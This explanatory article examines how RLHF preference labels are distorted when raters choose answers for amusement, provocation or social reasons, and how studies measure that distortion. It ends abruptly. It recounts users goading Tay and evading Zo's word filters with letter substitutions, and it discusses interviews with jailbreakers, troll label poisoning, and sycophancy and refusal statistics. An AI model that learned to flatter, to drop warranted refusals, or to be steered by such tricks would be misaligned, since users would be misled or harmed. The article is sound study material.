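# How raters' amusement, provocation and social motives distort human preference data for RLHF

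## How preference labels train a language model and what they are meant to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and developers still collect human choices. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers from data work platforms in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. RLHF treats every choice as a judgment of quality, including those people make because an answer is funny, because it breaks a rule, or because of who will see them choose it.

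A user might ask a model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer says, "Three to four days in a sealed container, if it went in soon after cooking." Another says, "Longer than your last relationship, genius. Rice is basically immortal. Give it two weeks and sniff it." The first answer is correct and dull. The second is funnier and ruder, and following its advice could make someone ill.

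If a rater (anyone whose choice between answers ends up as training or ranking data) votes for the second answer, the developer learns only that this person picked it over the first. The recorded data is the same whether the rater laughed, believes that rice keeps for two weeks, is tired of chatbots that sound like a leaflet, hit the wrong button, or thought it would be fun to teach a chatbot to insult people.

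### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, is the standard public account of the steps. The team began with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts for which hired workers had written good answers. The resulting model responded to requests instead of continuing them. Most of the comparisons used answers from models at this stage.

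To collect preference labels, developers give a language model a prompt and have it write several answers. The answers differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities. A rater compares the answers, and the software stores a preference label, which records that the rater chose one answer over another. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers trying out its models on a web page, and it had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time to speed up labeling. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 labels. Other collectors also ask how much better the chosen answer is. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which the developers reduced to a win or loss before training on it.

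The labels train the reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r, for a given prompt and answer. Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. It gets only pairs, so it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

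If the rude rice answer scores 1.2 and the plain one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since e^(−0.8) is about 0.449 and 1/1.449 is about 0.69, the reward model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would pick the rude answer. Equal scores would give 50 in 100. Only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers, not as a grade for goodness or anything else. Lambert also calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and nothing guarantees that human choices fit on a single scale.

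For each label, training computes a penalty for the reward model, −log P(chosen answer). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 for a vote for the rude answer and 1.17 for a vote for the plain one, because the model gave the second vote a lower probability. Training then shifts the scores slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Over a large dataset, the scores settle roughly where the predicted shares match the actual votes. If 69 in 100 raters pick the rude answer, the best fit is a score gap of 0.8, regardless of why they picked it.

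The last step uses the score as a reward. The policy (the language model under training) answers a fresh batch of prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case and with no human labels on them. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that chased the score without limit could end up exploiting the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The policy then maximises, on average,

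r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strict the penalty is.

Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into a habit in the model. Under the policy that does best on this objective, the odds between two answers equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β). Suppose the starting model writes the plain rice answer twenty times for every rude one, the rude answer scores 0.8 higher, and β is 0.2. The odds of the rude answer are then multiplied by e^4, or about 55, which moves them from 1 to 20 to roughly 2.7 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the optimum.

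### Who the raters are

- Contracted workers join a project after some selection and get detailed instructions; OpenAI hired about 40 of them for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.
- Crowdworkers pick up labelling tasks through a platform that stands between them and the developer.
- Volunteers label without pay, often for a dataset that anyone may use.
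- Arena visitors go to a public comparison site such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena), type a prompt of their own and vote between the answers of two unnamed models.
- Product users give feedback in passing, with a thumbs up, a heart, or a pick between two replies that the app has put side by side.
- Forum readers upvote replies to a post for the forum's own purposes, and a developer later treats the vote counts as choices between the replies.

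These people did not all answer the same question, and some answered none. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding on a message. About 0.1% of messages get a heart. A heart is not strictly a preference label, since the user has no second answer to compare. The reward model predicts how likely a response is to get a heart instead of which of two responses a user would prefer.

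Han and colleagues have a serious argument for using the heart reaction anyway. Contracted raters follow guidelines written by researchers, which may miss what everyday users care about. Han and colleagues are also careful to call the heart a proxy for satisfaction. But they noticed that people often use it to close a conversation on a warm note, and a heart pressed for that reason gives a developer little evidence about whether the answer was right.

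It is not settled how much the kind of rater matters. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, lists among the open questions whether labels from a workplace apply to end users, whether paid raters differ from volunteers, and whether raters follow the instructions or their own values.

### What the label is supposed to measure

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to work out what the writer of the prompt wanted and to consider truthfulness and potential harm. When these aims conflicted during training, helpfulness to the user came first. A vote was supposed to mean that the chosen response served the user better by these criteria.

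Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give three conditions for that reading to work. Each rater must have a preference, the labelling task must capture it, and pooling raters who disagree must recover the true signal. The vote for the rude rice answer can meet the first condition and fail the second, because the rater may sincerely have preferred the joke while the developer wanted to know about something else.

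A non-quality motive is a reason for a choice that is not among the criteria the data collector asked the rater to use. Whether amusement counts as one therefore depends on the question. If a company building a joke writer asks "which is funnier?", amusement is a proper reason to choose, and a rater who votes for the more accurate joke is not following the instructions. If the collector asks only which answer is better and gives no criteria, it is less clear which motives count, partly because people disagree about whether enjoyment can be part of quality. The definition doesn't apply to a user who leaves a heart that nobody asked for, so any error there is in how the developer interprets the heart.

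Motives unrelated to answer quality are easy to confuse with random errors such as misclicks and tired guesses. Purely random error favours neither answer, so it weakens the signal without reversing it. If 90% of raters favour the plain rice answer and one vote in ten flips by accident, the plain answer still gets 82% of the votes. A shared liking for jokes pushes votes towards the funnier answer, so collecting more votes from the same people will not average it out.

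In practice, though, labels that look like random noise can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like the work of someone with no opinion. But in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half.

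Factual mistakes are a different problem. A rater who votes for the rude answer because they think rice keeps for two weeks is following the instructions, but with bad information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers in its table of common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. These remedies do little about a rater who knows how long rice keeps and votes for the joke anyway.

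Distorted labels are hardest to distinguish from honest differences of taste. The same textbook gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose, and acknowledges that some tasks may have no single correct preference. Someone who marks down the plain rice answer for sounding stuffy is still judging how well it serves the reader. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters can interpret the criterion itself differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on, but all three are trying to answer the question.

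They also warn that checking a rater for consistency will not reveal this, because a person who always applies the same private interpretation gives the same answers every time. The same should be true of raters whose motives have nothing to do with quality. A rater who always votes for whichever response made them laugh would easily pass a repeat test and might look like one of the project's more dependable raters.

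### Why the data hide the reason

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. The reward model gets only a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they also collected an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no flags for things like made-up facts or content unsuitable for a customer assistant. Such flags would probably catch the rude rice answer. But neither the rating nor the flags record why a rater liked an answer, and the reward model's training formula uses only the pairs.

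To save money, a single rater labelled most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so there was usually no second label to compare with. Where the team did measure agreement, its training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The other 27% reflects some mixture of mistakes, ignorance, taste and motives unrelated to quality, and we can't work out the proportions from the labels alone. Some of the agreement may also be unrelated to quality, because two raters can choose the same response when it amuses them both.

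Written instructions help only with problems their author foresaw. For example, Lambert writes that the criteria a developer would think to give raters often do not cover the human weakness behind sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth.

Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the new raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had been trained on. This is good evidence that the scores capture something the raters have in common, but the test cannot show whether that includes a sense of humour.

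## Why raters choose answers for reasons other than quality

Much of the evidence about why people reward a joke or goad a chatbot comes from outside preference labelling. Researchers have read chat logs, interviewed people who attack language models, and compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm promotes with the posts that users say they want. This work shows fairly clearly that people have such motives, but it did not measure how often those motives decide a vote between two answers.

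### The motives and the labels they would leave

Amusement is the simplest of these reasons. A rater reads the two rice answers, laughs at the line about the last relationship, and picks the answer that contains it. If many raters do this, funnier answers gain votes on many kinds of prompts, including those where nobody asked for humour. The effect should be largest when the two answers are otherwise about equally good, because a laugh is then enough to decide the choice.

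Other raters enjoy provocation or like to see a chatbot break its limits. Suppose a prompt asks for an insulting poem about the user's boss, and one answer is a refusal while the other is a clumsy but vicious limerick. These raters vote for the limerick, however bad it is. A prompt about spreadsheet formulas has no limit to break, so they probably vote like everyone else on it, and their average agreement with other raters would look normal. Their vote for the limerick also looks the same as the vote of someone who thinks the refusal was unhelpful, which is a judgment of quality.

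Some raters vote with other people in mind. A rater who wants approval may pick the answer that would look best in a screenshot. Such votes should change with the audience, much as forum upvotes can shift when readers see how others have voted. A rater with strong group loyalties may pick whichever answer flatters their party or country. These votes roughly cancel out in the pooled data if the two sides supply equal numbers of raters, but if most raters come from one side, the reward model learns that side's preference.

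A rater may also want to influence the model. Someone who is fed up with chatbots lecturing them might vote against every answer that contains a warning, hoping that the next model will give fewer. They would do this even when the warning is useful, such as advice to put rice in the fridge soon after cooking. This rater sincerely thinks the lesson is good for the model, whereas a troll deliberately gives false labels or tries to teach the system bad behaviour.

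Some raters just want to finish. Workers who are paid a fixed amount per comparison can earn more per hour by hurrying. Survey researchers are familiar with both respondents who rush and respondents who give joke answers.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu et al., 2022) compares the harm done by mischievous and careless labellers, using simulated people who label messages as safe or unsafe. The standard troll gave the opposite of the correct label 80% of the time, while the "lazy troll" added random noise. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had an error rate of 4% on clean test data when all the labellers were honest. The error rate rose to 31% when standard trolls supplied half the training data, and to 16% when lazy trolls did. Because the trolls were simulated, these results don't show how common either pattern is among real labellers.

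The same difference appears in preference labels. If people who click at random replace a fifth of the raters, the plain rice answer's share drops from 90% to 82%, just as it did with accidental flips. If the replacements deliberately vote against their own judgment, it drops to 74%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5 in the random case and to just over 1 in the deliberate one. The plain answer still wins in both cases, but trolls may concentrate on one kind of prompt, where they could outnumber the other raters.

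Haste can also push votes in one direction. A rater who reads only the first line will favour answers with confident openings, and one who judges by length will favour either long answers or short ones. Always clicking the left-hand answer does little harm if the software shuffles the positions.

### Why people goad chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users. Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that it produced more than 93,000 tweets, and quote a Microsoft researcher who called it "really designed to be entertainment". Users goaded it into praising Hitler and calling the moon landings a hoax. Microsoft shut it down within a day and blamed a coordinated attack.

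In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue that the attack on Tay does not excuse Microsoft. The company had filtered Tay's language and tested it with users. But they write that any software that learns from the public is open to such attacks, because its developers cannot know how it will behave once it has learned. Developers should therefore expect abuse. They recommend that learning begin in a controlled setting with volunteers, and that something like a university's ethics board review such systems before release.

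Miller and colleagues also argue that if Microsoft's staff had checked Tay's tweets before anyone else saw them, the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded and would have lost their "large public stage". This assumes that the attackers wanted to be seen, which is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the events and did not ask the attackers. Tay also learned from messages, not votes, so the case is a precedent for people deliberately teaching a system bad behaviour, but it doesn't show how far such people can distort preference labels.

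Tay's successor, Zo, ran from late 2016 to 2019 and also attracted users who tried to make it say offensive things. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes a post on the forum 4chan that explained how to do this. Users replaced letters with digits and used innocent words with a second meaning, and Microsoft's list of trigger words and phrases grew to more than 100,000 entries. The paper also cites a 2015 comparison in which profanity appeared in 80% of exchanges with an older bot, Cleverbot, and 15% of exchanges between people.

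Analysts went through the complete chat logs of 2,000 users to find out why people talked to Zo. They identified seven main motivations and 18 finer ones, many of which overlapped. A whole conversation gives more clues about a person's motives than a preference label does, but the analysts were still guessing from behaviour.

*How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot research, notes that people often use abuse to test how a bot reacts socially. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk to people who post toxic comments, reports that those who tried to troll the bots soon got bored and gave up. A calm bot seems to offer little to someone who wants a reaction. If the same holds for raters, those who want a reaction will vote for the answer that rises to the provocation over the one that stays polite.

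*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the best account of these motives in people's own words. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, the researchers interviewed 28 people who try to make language models break their rules. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included security researchers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men; the interviewers approached twelve people who weren't, and only four agreed to talk.

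More than half of the participants did it simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also curious about what the models could do, or worried about the harm the models might cause if nobody exposed their weaknesses. Some had professional reasons. When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many participants mentioned getting credit for adding to a discussion or attention for their posts. One, who had a background in improvised comedy, described publishing the results and answering the people who responded as part of the play.

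Another participant couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and Drax, so they asked for a story in which the two discuss their inner feelings in the woods. The story ended in manly hugs, and the participant found it funnier than the fight would have been. Surprise was a large part of the fun for the participants. Inie and colleagues note that when the same people used models for ordinary purposes, they judged answers by whether they were useful or saved time, but they applied other criteria when attacking the models.

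The participants were people who attacked chatbots in their free time. A contracted rater with two hundred comparisons left may feel very differently. The researchers also sought out people who share their attacks openly, so the study probably overstates how common social motives are among people who play with chatbots alone. All the participants said they meant no harm, but the researchers acknowledge that few people would admit to illegal activity in an interview.

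### What people choose and what they endorse

A person can sincerely choose something and still wish they were offered less of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The guest would have welcomed the refill if the bowl had held salad.

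They turn this into a model of a person scrolling through posts. The person has an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that the impulsive side moves on to the next post without consulting the reflective side. The authors call this "moreishness".

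The expected number of posts viewed, T, and the expected net value to the reflective side, S, are then

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the person wanted to see. The second covers the posts they keep scrolling through after the reflective side has had enough, each of which wastes W. If S would be negative, the person stays away altogether. With the invented values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, more moreish posts have this effect:

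| Moreishness p | Posts viewed T | Net value S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only T would conclude that it was steadily improving. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, viewing peaks exactly where the person gets nothing out of the visit. Beyond that point the person quits. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it goes wrong because it treats what they do as proof of what they want.

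They also show that appealing to impulse need not be bad. If more moreish posts are also more valuable, say v = 2 + 0.8p, the net value in the example rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Humour in an answer could work the same way. A little may keep someone reading a useful explanation, while too much gets in the way of it.

The model applies to preference labels only by analogy, because a rater comparing two answers isn't stuck in an endless feed. But the developer shares the platform's basic problem. An answer can win more votes because it has become more useful or more tempting, and the developer can't tell which from the vote count.

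Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply, retweet or linger. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

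Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter had already found in internal tests that this ranking made people spend more time on the site.

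These results support a limited version of the worry. The preference gaps are small, and for tweets as a whole, what people engaged with was a reasonable guide to what they said they wanted. The two differed more on political content, where anger was also most prominent. The study observed each participant at only one point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

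Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. People may still want to see their opponents insulted after thinking about what they want, which would mean that group loyalty isn't only an impulse. The researchers caution that the small pool of tweets may have contained little civil content from the other side.

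Preference labels fall somewhere between the survey answers and the Twitter engagement that this study compared. A paid rater has time to think about a question, so their label is closer to a survey answer, while a heart left in passing on a chatbot's reply is closer to a retweet. The gap between what people choose and what they endorse is therefore probably larger for casual feedback than for paid comparisons, but developers can't use the Twitter figures to estimate its size in either case.

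### Is enjoyment part of quality?

When someone asks for a joke, the funnier answer is better. When someone asks whether rice left out overnight is safe for a toddler, a joke in place of the answer is a failure, however funny. People mostly agree on these cases. An answer that gives the correct advice and adds an unrequested joke is harder to judge.

A joke can reasonably count in an answer's favour, because many people want playful conversation from a chatbot. Microsoft designed XiaoIce, the bot whose technology it used to build Tay, around silliness and idle chatter. Neff and Nagy report that XiaoIce had 20 million registered users in 2016, mainly in China. Brinkman and Grudin suggest that today's systems might also benefit from being more engaging. An answer that people enjoy is better for them in at least one respect, so a developer who treats every vote for humour as an error will train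 a duller model than its users want.

Some would go further and say that free choice is the only standard of quality. On this view, a developer who discounts votes for the rude rice answer is replacing the users' taste with its own. The objection has some force against Kleinberg and colleagues, who openly and simply decide to treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. The person who laughed is the same person who later wished for a plain answer, and it isn't obvious why the later wish should always take priority. The Twitter results also give little reason to think that reflection makes people's preferences nobler.

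Even if free choice is the only standard, someone still has to decide which choice counts. A vote records which of two answers a person likes better at that moment, but training uses it to shape how the model answers everyone, repeatedly. Someone might freely pick one insult about their love life and still refuse a chatbot that insults them every time they ask about leftovers. The joke is new only once, and the rater who votes for it usually doesn't need the advice about the food.

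This seems the stronger argument, at least where a wrong answer could hurt someone. But a developer can't use it to work out how much humour people want. That would require asking people about repeated use or observing it, and stated preferences can be unstable too. The argument also applies to dull answers. A rater may pick the sober answer because it seems responsible in a test, and still prefer some humour in a chatbot they use every day.

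## What the chosen answers reveal: jokes, refusals and toxic content in preference datasets

Preference labels don't record raters' reasons, but the datasets include the text of both answers, so researchers can search thousands of labeled pairs for what the chosen answers have in common.

### Comparing winners and losers

When only one answer in each pair has a joke, the share of pairs that the joking answer wins can be a misleading measure of whether raters like jokes, because answers that differ in one way usually differ in others too. Suppose that in 800 pairs the joking answer is much shorter than the other one and wins 40% of the time, while in another 200 pairs the answers are equally long and the joking answer wins 55% of the time. The joking answer wins only 43% of all 1,000 pairs, so raters seem to dislike jokes, although in this invented example they slightly favour jokes and dislike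 short answers.

Regression deals with this by estimating several effects at once. The researcher builds each answer's score out of named features, here jokes and length, and puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(β · (jokes in A − jokes in B) + γ · (length of A − length of B))

A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes. β is the effect of a joke when the two answers are equally long. Because β is hard to picture, researchers often convert it into a win-rate change, which is how much an answer's chance of being chosen changes when it has the feature and the other measured features stay fixed.

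LMArena's developers use the same idea to correct their leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each model a Bradley-Terry score, s, based on arena votes. A model can pick up votes by writing long answers full of headings and bold text, so in 2024 the developers introduced "style control", which adds a term for such differences:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B))

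Votes that style can explain now go towards γ instead of the model's score. In 2025 the developers added a similar correction for sentiment, the emotional tone of an answer. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites both corrections as responses to weaknesses people had noticed in the arena's rankings.

Style control tries to remove the whole effect of formatting, but some of that effect may be deserved, because headings help a reader find a step in long instructions. The method also works only for features that someone chose to measure.

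### Looking for features nobody named

Findeis and other researchers developed Inverse Constitutional AI, which derives its list of features from the data. It reverses Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles that a language model uses to judge answers. In the inverse method, a language model reads individual pairs along with the raters' choices and proposes principles that would explain those choices, such as "choose the more detailed answer". The software then groups similar principles and tests how well each one predicts the raters' choices.

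VibeCheck, a 2025 method by Dunlap and colleagues, uses language models in a similar way to describe how the answers of two models differ. One model may turn out to be friendlier, for example, or more formal. Findeis and colleagues took some of these differences into Feedback Forensics, their own toolkit, which can discover traits automatically but which they mostly ran with a fixed list. For each trait, a language model picks the answer that shows more of it, and the toolkit compares these picks with the human votes. The result is a number called strength:

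strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. The toolkit shuffles the order of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is twice the observed agreement minus 1. If a trait separates the answers in 10% of pairs and voters choose the answer with more of it in a quarter of those pairs, κ is −0.5 and strength is −0.05.

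In 10,000 English arena conversations from the summer of 2024, structured formatting had the highest strength, 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. An avoidant tone scored −0.07 and refusing to answer −0.05. Any rare trait will have a strength close to zero, even if it nearly always decides the vote when it occurs, so the score for refusals doesn't show that they are unimportant.

Findeis and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same answers. Verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. They also state that their method can't establish causes or intentions. Answers with a particular trait can win votes even if no rater meant to reward that trait.

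### How *What's in My Human Feedback?* works

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features without first asking a language model to guess at principles. They studied seven datasets and removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, where raters may simply choose the correct response.

The researchers first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. Nobody can read the resulting difference directly, so they use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rebuild the difference from only a few features. It has 32 features for the whole dataset and uses about four of them for any one pair. For the two rice answers, these might correspond to joking, insulting the user and giving storage instructions.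 A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does. The researchers don't use the votes at this stage.

To name each feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and ask it to describe the difference. They do this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose labels best match the feature's values. If even the best match isn't statistically significant, they drop the feature. In the arena data, they kept 22 of the 32 features.

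Only then do the votes come in. For each feature separately, the researchers fit

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α + β · feature + γ · length difference)

where α allows for a general lean towards one position. This formula controls for length and nothing else, so the effects of two related features, such as refusing and hedging, may partly overlap.

The method's features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. On arena votes, the features came close to the reward model, at 0.70 against 0.72. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, they reached only 0.59 against 0.79, so most of what drives the choices there is still unexplained.

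In a comparison on five datasets, 43 of the method's 50 strongest features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of 50 for the older Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 of the new method's features and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

One check compared the autoencoder's features with the raters' own explanations. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday choices, some raters wrote a sentence or two about why they had picked an answer. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the features that the autoencoder had found in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random. This is decent evidence that people notice these features, but weaker evidence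 about their motives, because a match counted even if the rater liked what the feature described and the feature's direction implied the opposite, and because people are often poor at explaining their own choices.

In the same dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win-rate change of −34 percentage points, one of the largest effects. Raters seem to have rejected these answers because they were irrelevant, not out of hostility to environmentalism, so a feature alone can suggest the wrong motive. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the user's request. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got a lecture on renting clothes. Hostility is also a less likely explanation because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

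### What the measurements say about jokes

The table gives some of Movva and colleagues' results. The win-rate change is how often answers win when they have more of a feature than their rival, minus how often they win when they have less. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, a change of −31 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%. The last column gives the win rate of the answer with more of each feature.

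| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs with the feature | Wins per 100 such pairs, at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% | 34.5 |
| LMArena | Hedges or stays noncommittal | −21 | 22% | 39.5 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and description | −14 | 9% | 43 |
| LMArena | Writes explicit or erotic content instead of refusing | +1 | 8% | 50.5 |
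| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% | 59.5 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% | 53.5 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% | 51.5 |
| Reddit | Makes a curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3 | 10% | 48.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% | 43 |
| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% | 57 |

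The Reddit data consist of pairs of comments on the same post, where the winner has at least twice as many upvotes. When one comment joked and the other gave advice, the joke won about 51 or 52 times in 100. Concise, direct advice had an effect ten times as large. The joke effect may not be real, since only 12 of the 25 Reddit features were statistically significant and 15 had larger effects than the joke. Dismissive quips, which are probably closer to the rude rice answer, did slightly worse than other comments.

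Movva and colleagues also compared the datasets directly. They had a language model mark which answer in each of 10,000 pairs per dataset had more of certain features, including flippant jokes in place of substantive advice. These jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and in the arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters also strongly preferred an informal tone, a feature that combined jokes, exclamations and emojis. In PRISM, where people from varied backgrounds discussed contentious topics with 21 models, the same tone hurt answers more than any other feature. Findeis and colleagues likewise found, using a different method, that PRISM's raters preferred more polite and less casual language.

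Some groups of raters reward jokes, but the only clear figure for how people vote on jokes given in place of advice is small, at 3 points. There are several reasons not to generalize from it.

Large effects can cancel out in an average. If a joke gained 20 points on light-hearted prompts and lost 14 on serious ones, and both kinds were equally common, the average would be +3. The method cannot easily detect this because its features describe only the answers. Adding information about the prompt hardly improved its predictions on average, though it helped more on HH-RLHF.

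Averages can hide differences between people too. In a dataset where each label comes from one voter, a 3-point effect could mean that everyone leans very slightly towards jokes, or that 3% of voters always choose the joke and the rest have no preference. Either way, the joke wins 51.5 times in 100. Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

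A dataset also can't measure raters' preference for a quality that doesn't vary between the answers. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to express diverse values, and differ mostly in topic and values. None of the features found there, or of the 22 found in the arena data, concerns humour. This could be because raters are indifferent to jokes, or because the models seldom told any. If developers train later models to joke more, voters will have more chances to reward humour.

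Another gap is that Movva and colleagues might have filtered out the rice question along with the maths problems, because it has a more or less correct answer. Their results are therefore least informative about jokes that replace a correct fact, which are the jokes most likely to do harm.

The largest humour effect in the paper comes from Tülu 3, a collection of preference data for training open models, where a serious tone without playful elements carried a 12-point penalty. But a language model rated the Tülu 3 answers, so a preference for jokes in a dataset doesn't by itself show that people found them funny.

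### Refusals and toxic answers in the arena

Refusing was the least popular of all the arena features, at −31 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The other answer often contained unsafe material, and voters overwhelmingly chose it. On similar requests, HH-RLHF raters tended to do the opposite, marking down answers that engaged with violence or crime by 14 points. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train their reward models on contradictory preferences.

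The arena result is nearly the same measurement as the strength of −0.05 that Findeis and colleagues found for refusals, although it looks much larger. Strength multiplies the effect by how often the trait occurs, and −0.31 × 0.16 is −0.05. The close match is partly luck, because the teams used different samples and different ways of detecting refusals. Refusals are rare in the arena, but they make a large difference when they occur.

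Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, found the same pattern while looking for models' weaknesses. Their tool sorts a benchmark's prompts into a tree of skills and compares models on each branch. On one arena branch, about inclusive and ethical communication on sensitive subjects, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. This was strange because the branch seemed to test exactly what the larger models' developers had worked on. But it contained many toxic requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of its prompts, compared with 4.7% across the whole benchmark.

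The researchers then took every pair in the benchmark in which the tool flagged one answer as toxic and not the other. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.89% of these pairs. They did not prefer the non-toxic answer in 71.98%, a figure that includes ties. The rest follows by subtraction:

- The toxic answer won 50.89% of the pairs.
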